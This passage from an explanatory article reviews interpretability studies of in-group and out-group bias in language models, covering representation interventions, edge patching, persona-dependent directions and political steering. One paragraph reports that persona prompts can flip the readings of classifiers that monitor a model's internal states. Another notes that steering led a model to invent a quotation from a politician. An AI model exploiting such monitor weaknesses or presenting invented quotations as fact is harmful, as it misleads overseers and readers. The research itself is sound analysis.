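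There are good reasons to suspect that the interventions damaged the model. In the warmth experiment, the results became erratic after about 40 rounds, which the researchers attributed to the destruction of the underlying language model. The full effect of reducing detail appeared only at 48 rounds, later than that. Training on party labels had done some harm even before the interventions. Given "Happy", a blank, and a message about a new bill, the original BERTweet suggested "birthday" and "anniversary", whereas the trained version suggested "sworn" and the fragment "opport". After a push towards coldness, it suggested words like "killing" and "opposition", which match the intended tone but make no sense in the sentence.

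According to an appendix to the paper, the interventions preserved the language model's integrity. The evidence is how often the correct word was among the model's top 100 guesses for a blank, which is a lenient test. A damaged classifier can still give the same answer for every tweet, so a graph in which all the tweets end up in-group could result from either a real effect of vagueness or a model that can no longer tell tweets apart.

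The random changes were meant to guard against this, and they show that not just any disturbance produces the effect. But a random direction probably holds less of the information the model uses than one picked out by a classifier, so random changes may do less damage. A stronger control would shift the tweets' representations along directions for an irrelevant feature that the model also represents, such as whether a tweet is in the past tense.

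Other research suggests that this problem is hard to avoid. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on BERT's representation of singular and plural nouns. They measured how completely each method changed the intended property and how well it preserved another property. Every method involved a tradeoff between the two, and none was reliable in all layers. Simple linear methods, including AlterRep, did better in later layers, which supports the choice of layer 11.

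Many rounds also don't guarantee that a property is gone. When Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues removed gender from a set of word representations in 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at recovering it fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network's accuracy was still 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection could block linear classifiers about as well as many rounds, while disturbing the other information less. Repeating the tweet experiment with a single direction for detail would be an easy way to check whether the result at 48 rounds was real.

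### Tracing group bias through a model's connections

AlterRep changes a token's whole list of numbers at one layer. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama and colleagues, October 2026) instead looks for the individual connections that contribute to us-and-them bias in four base models: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

Their 660 prompts combined 165 identities with four openings, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The identities included Democrats, Republicans and ten kinds of sports fan, such as supporters of the Yankees and the Red Sox, two rival baseball teams. But the researchers give results only for all the identities together, so we can't tell what the results were for sports fans alone.

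A model of this type consists of many small units, which pass their outputs to units in later layers. An edge is a connection between two units. By the researchers' count, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama-3 has 542,257. The direct way to test an edge is to run a prompt, replace the signal on that edge with the signal from an altered prompt, and measure how much the result changes. Doing this half a million times is slow, so the researchers used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from far fewer runs:

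Edge score = |∇L · (a_original − a_altered)|

The a terms are the sending unit's outputs for the original and altered prompts, L is the result being measured, and ∇L is how sensitive L is to small changes at the receiving unit. An edge scores highly if its signal differs between the two prompts and L depends on that signal. The formula assumes that L changes in proportion to the signal, so it can be wrong when the prompts produce very different signals.

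For L, the researchers measured how cheerful the model's next word was likely to be:

L = (1/m) Σ (P₊ − P₋)

Here m is the number of prompts. P₊ is the combined probability of happy words among the model's most likely next tokens, and P₋ is the same for sad words. Happy words score above 6 on the word-happiness dictionary's 9-point scale, and sad words score below 4. If the combined probability after "We are so" is 0.40 for happy words and 0.12 for sad words, L is 0.28 for that prompt.

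The researchers altered the prompts in two ways. One replaced the identity with a meaningless placeholder ("Consider yourself abc. We are so"), and the other swapped the pronoun ("Consider yourself liberals. They are so"). They used the placeholder for their main experiments because small sets of edges then came closer to reproducing the full model's score. As a result, those experiments pick out edges that respond to the naming of a group, whereas the pronoun swap would pick out edges that respond to the difference between "we" and "they".

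### Happier next words about "them"

The paper describes us-and-them bias as more positive text about "us" than about "them". Its own next-word scores show the opposite in all four models:

| Model | Next word: "we" / "they" | 30-token text: "we" / "they" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 / 0.293 | 0.227 / 0.168 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 / 0.289 | 0.223 / 0.166 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 / 0.246 | 0.228 / 0.119 |
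| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 / 0.267 | 0.222 / 0.165 |

The "they" figures in the next-word column are values of L, the probability of happy words minus the probability of sad words, so a higher figure is more positive, even though the paper labels them "outgroup negativity". The researchers also treat a lower L as more negative when they compare it with two established tests of stereotyping. They report P₊ separately, and subtracting L from it gives P₋. On these definitions, sad words were less likely after "they" than after "we" in every model (0.076 against 0.083 in Llama-3, for example).

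The longer texts do show the expected bias. The models continued 75 matched pairs of prompts for 30 tokens, and in all four models the text about "us" was happier than the text about "them", by a statistically significant margin. The paper says the next-word difference persists in the longer texts, but it actually reverses.

The longer texts better reflect what a reader would see, since a single word can mislead. For example, "better" is a positive word, but "We deserve better" is a complaint. This is a problem for the rest of the study, because the researchers chose their edges using the next-word score. Those edges may affect whether the next word is positive but have little to do with whether a longer passage favours "us".

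It is unclear whether "they" in these prompts means the named group or its rivals, as with "As Republicans, they are" in the earlier pronoun tests.

### Shared edges and the effect of patching them

The researchers ranked the edges separately for "we" prompts and "they" prompts, and counted how many of the top 300 appeared in both lists. They then patched the top 1% of edges, replacing their signals with those from altered prompts, and did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active edges:

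| Model | Top edges in both lists | Fall in bias score: top 1% | Fall in bias score: random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 76% | 3.24% | 1.62% |
| GPT-2 Large | 69% | 14.76% | 5.69% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51% | 26.41% | 6.27% |
| Llama-3 8B | 33% | 35.60% | 9.88% |

Even the 33% overlap in Llama-3 is hundreds of times what chance would produce, so the model processes the two kinds of prompt partly through the same edges. Prama and colleagues suggest that larger models separate them more, but size can't be the whole reason, because Llama-2 and Llama-3 are almost equally large and have the same number of edges, yet their overlaps differ by 18 points. It is also unclear how much overlap to expect if a model processed both kinds of prompt in the same way. To estimate this, the researchers could have split the "we" prompts in half, ranked the edges for each half, and compared the lists. If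 those lists overlapped by only 40%, the 33% overlap between the two kinds of prompt would be unremarkable.

In the patching experiments, the top edges influence the score twice as much as random ones in GPT-2 Small and about four times as much in both Llama models. However, if the bias score here is L, as in the rest of the paper, a fall of 35.60% means that the model's next words became less cheerful, not that the gap between "us" and "them" narrowed. For "they" prompts, a lower L would even be a move towards hostility.

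Patching also severely damaged the models. In Llama-3, patching the top 1% of edges lowered performance by 21% on a test of judging grammar and by 54% on a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday situations. Llama-3's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 101,000, not far from the 128,256 it would have if it chose at random from its vocabulary.

The researchers conclude that the edges behind the bias are entangled with general language ability. They may be right, but patching random edges harmed Llama-3 about as much on the first two tests (19% and 50%) and raised its perplexity three times as much. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from patching thousands of edges at once, whichever edges they are. To show entanglement, the researchers would need a gentler intervention that leaves the model working when applied to random edges.

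### From GPT-2 to newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, BERTweet from 2020 and Llama-3 from 2024, and none of the versions in these experiments is a modern chatbot. They are useful for developing methods because researchers can inspect and alter every number in them, which outsiders cannot do with the leading commercial models. But a list of important edges in one model is unlikely to apply to another, since it may no longer hold even for the same model after further training. After Llama-2 was trained on the works of Shakespeare, only 2% of its top edges for "we" prompts were still among the top 300. After ION, the training on neutral judgements, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "we", while GPT-2 Small kept 98%.

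Broader patterns seem to carry over better. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models from four families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They built directions from pairs of contrasting words, including one from "them" to "us" and one from "conservative" to "liberal". They then measured how closely the directions aligned, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

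In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, the directions for "liberal" and "us" were almost unrelated. Their alignment rose to 0.52 when the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, and fell to −0.48 when it told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, so "us" became associated with "conservative" instead. The alignment between "liberal" and "good" also reversed, from 0.39 with the Democrat persona to −0.47 with the Republican one. Across 528 pairs of directions, the differences between the two personas were similar from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.84.

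This suggests that a party becomes "us" inside these models when the prompt makes it so. It also supports the view that "We are", with no persona, could be spoken by anyone. The alignments also had some effect on output. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B along one direction while it judged words on another, for example towards "liberal" while it decided whether a word was good or bad. Differences between the two personas in how directions aligned tended to go with differences in how the push affected their answers (a correlation of 0.69). These were one-word judgements of common words, though, so they don't show how a persona would describe its opponents.

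The reversal could also make a tool that monitors a model's internal representations unreliable. Kozlowski and colleagues tested three classifiers that had learned, without personas, to recognize morally acceptable actions. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the classifiers' median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% when the model had a liberal persona, and between 67% and 97% when it had a conservative one. A monitor for partisan hostility would need to be tested with personas from both sides before anyone relied on it.

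### Steering a model's politics

Researchers can also shift a model's internal representations along a political direction while it writes. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) found such directions in three 7-billion-parameter models by having them write as 552 American politicians whose voting records were known. Shifting the representations along these directions made the models' statements on subjects like immigration and gun control more liberal or more conservative, although very strong shifts made the text incoherent. The study did not test how the models frame in-groups and out-groups.

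Tam used tweets from Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, and came closer to testing how a model describes the other side. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with "the radical left" after a push towards the Republican side, and called Sanders a champion of the working class after a push towards the Democratic side. The pushes seemed to change which side the model was writing from. With the direction removed, it gave a plain account of his career.

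This is one of a handful of examples Tam published from 150 political prompts, without reporting how often steering worked. Some of the others are much messier. After a push to the right, the model called packing the Supreme Court "a power grab by Trump". With the partisan direction removed, it still wrote that Medicare for All would be a step back for patient care. Even the gentlest push produced a quotation attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks that Tam could not trace to anything Brooks had said.

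Steering a model along a partisan direction changes the side it speaks for and also brings in any hostility that accompanies that side. Changing the hostility separately would require a direction for hostility itself. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) describes one way to find such a direction. Simulated agents responded to encounters with out-group members, such as meeting one in a shop, and the researchers subtracted the model's average internal state during non-hostile behaviour from its average during hostile behaviour. With a direction like that, someone could reduce the hostility of a simulated Yankees fan and then check whether the fan still wanted the Yankees to win.
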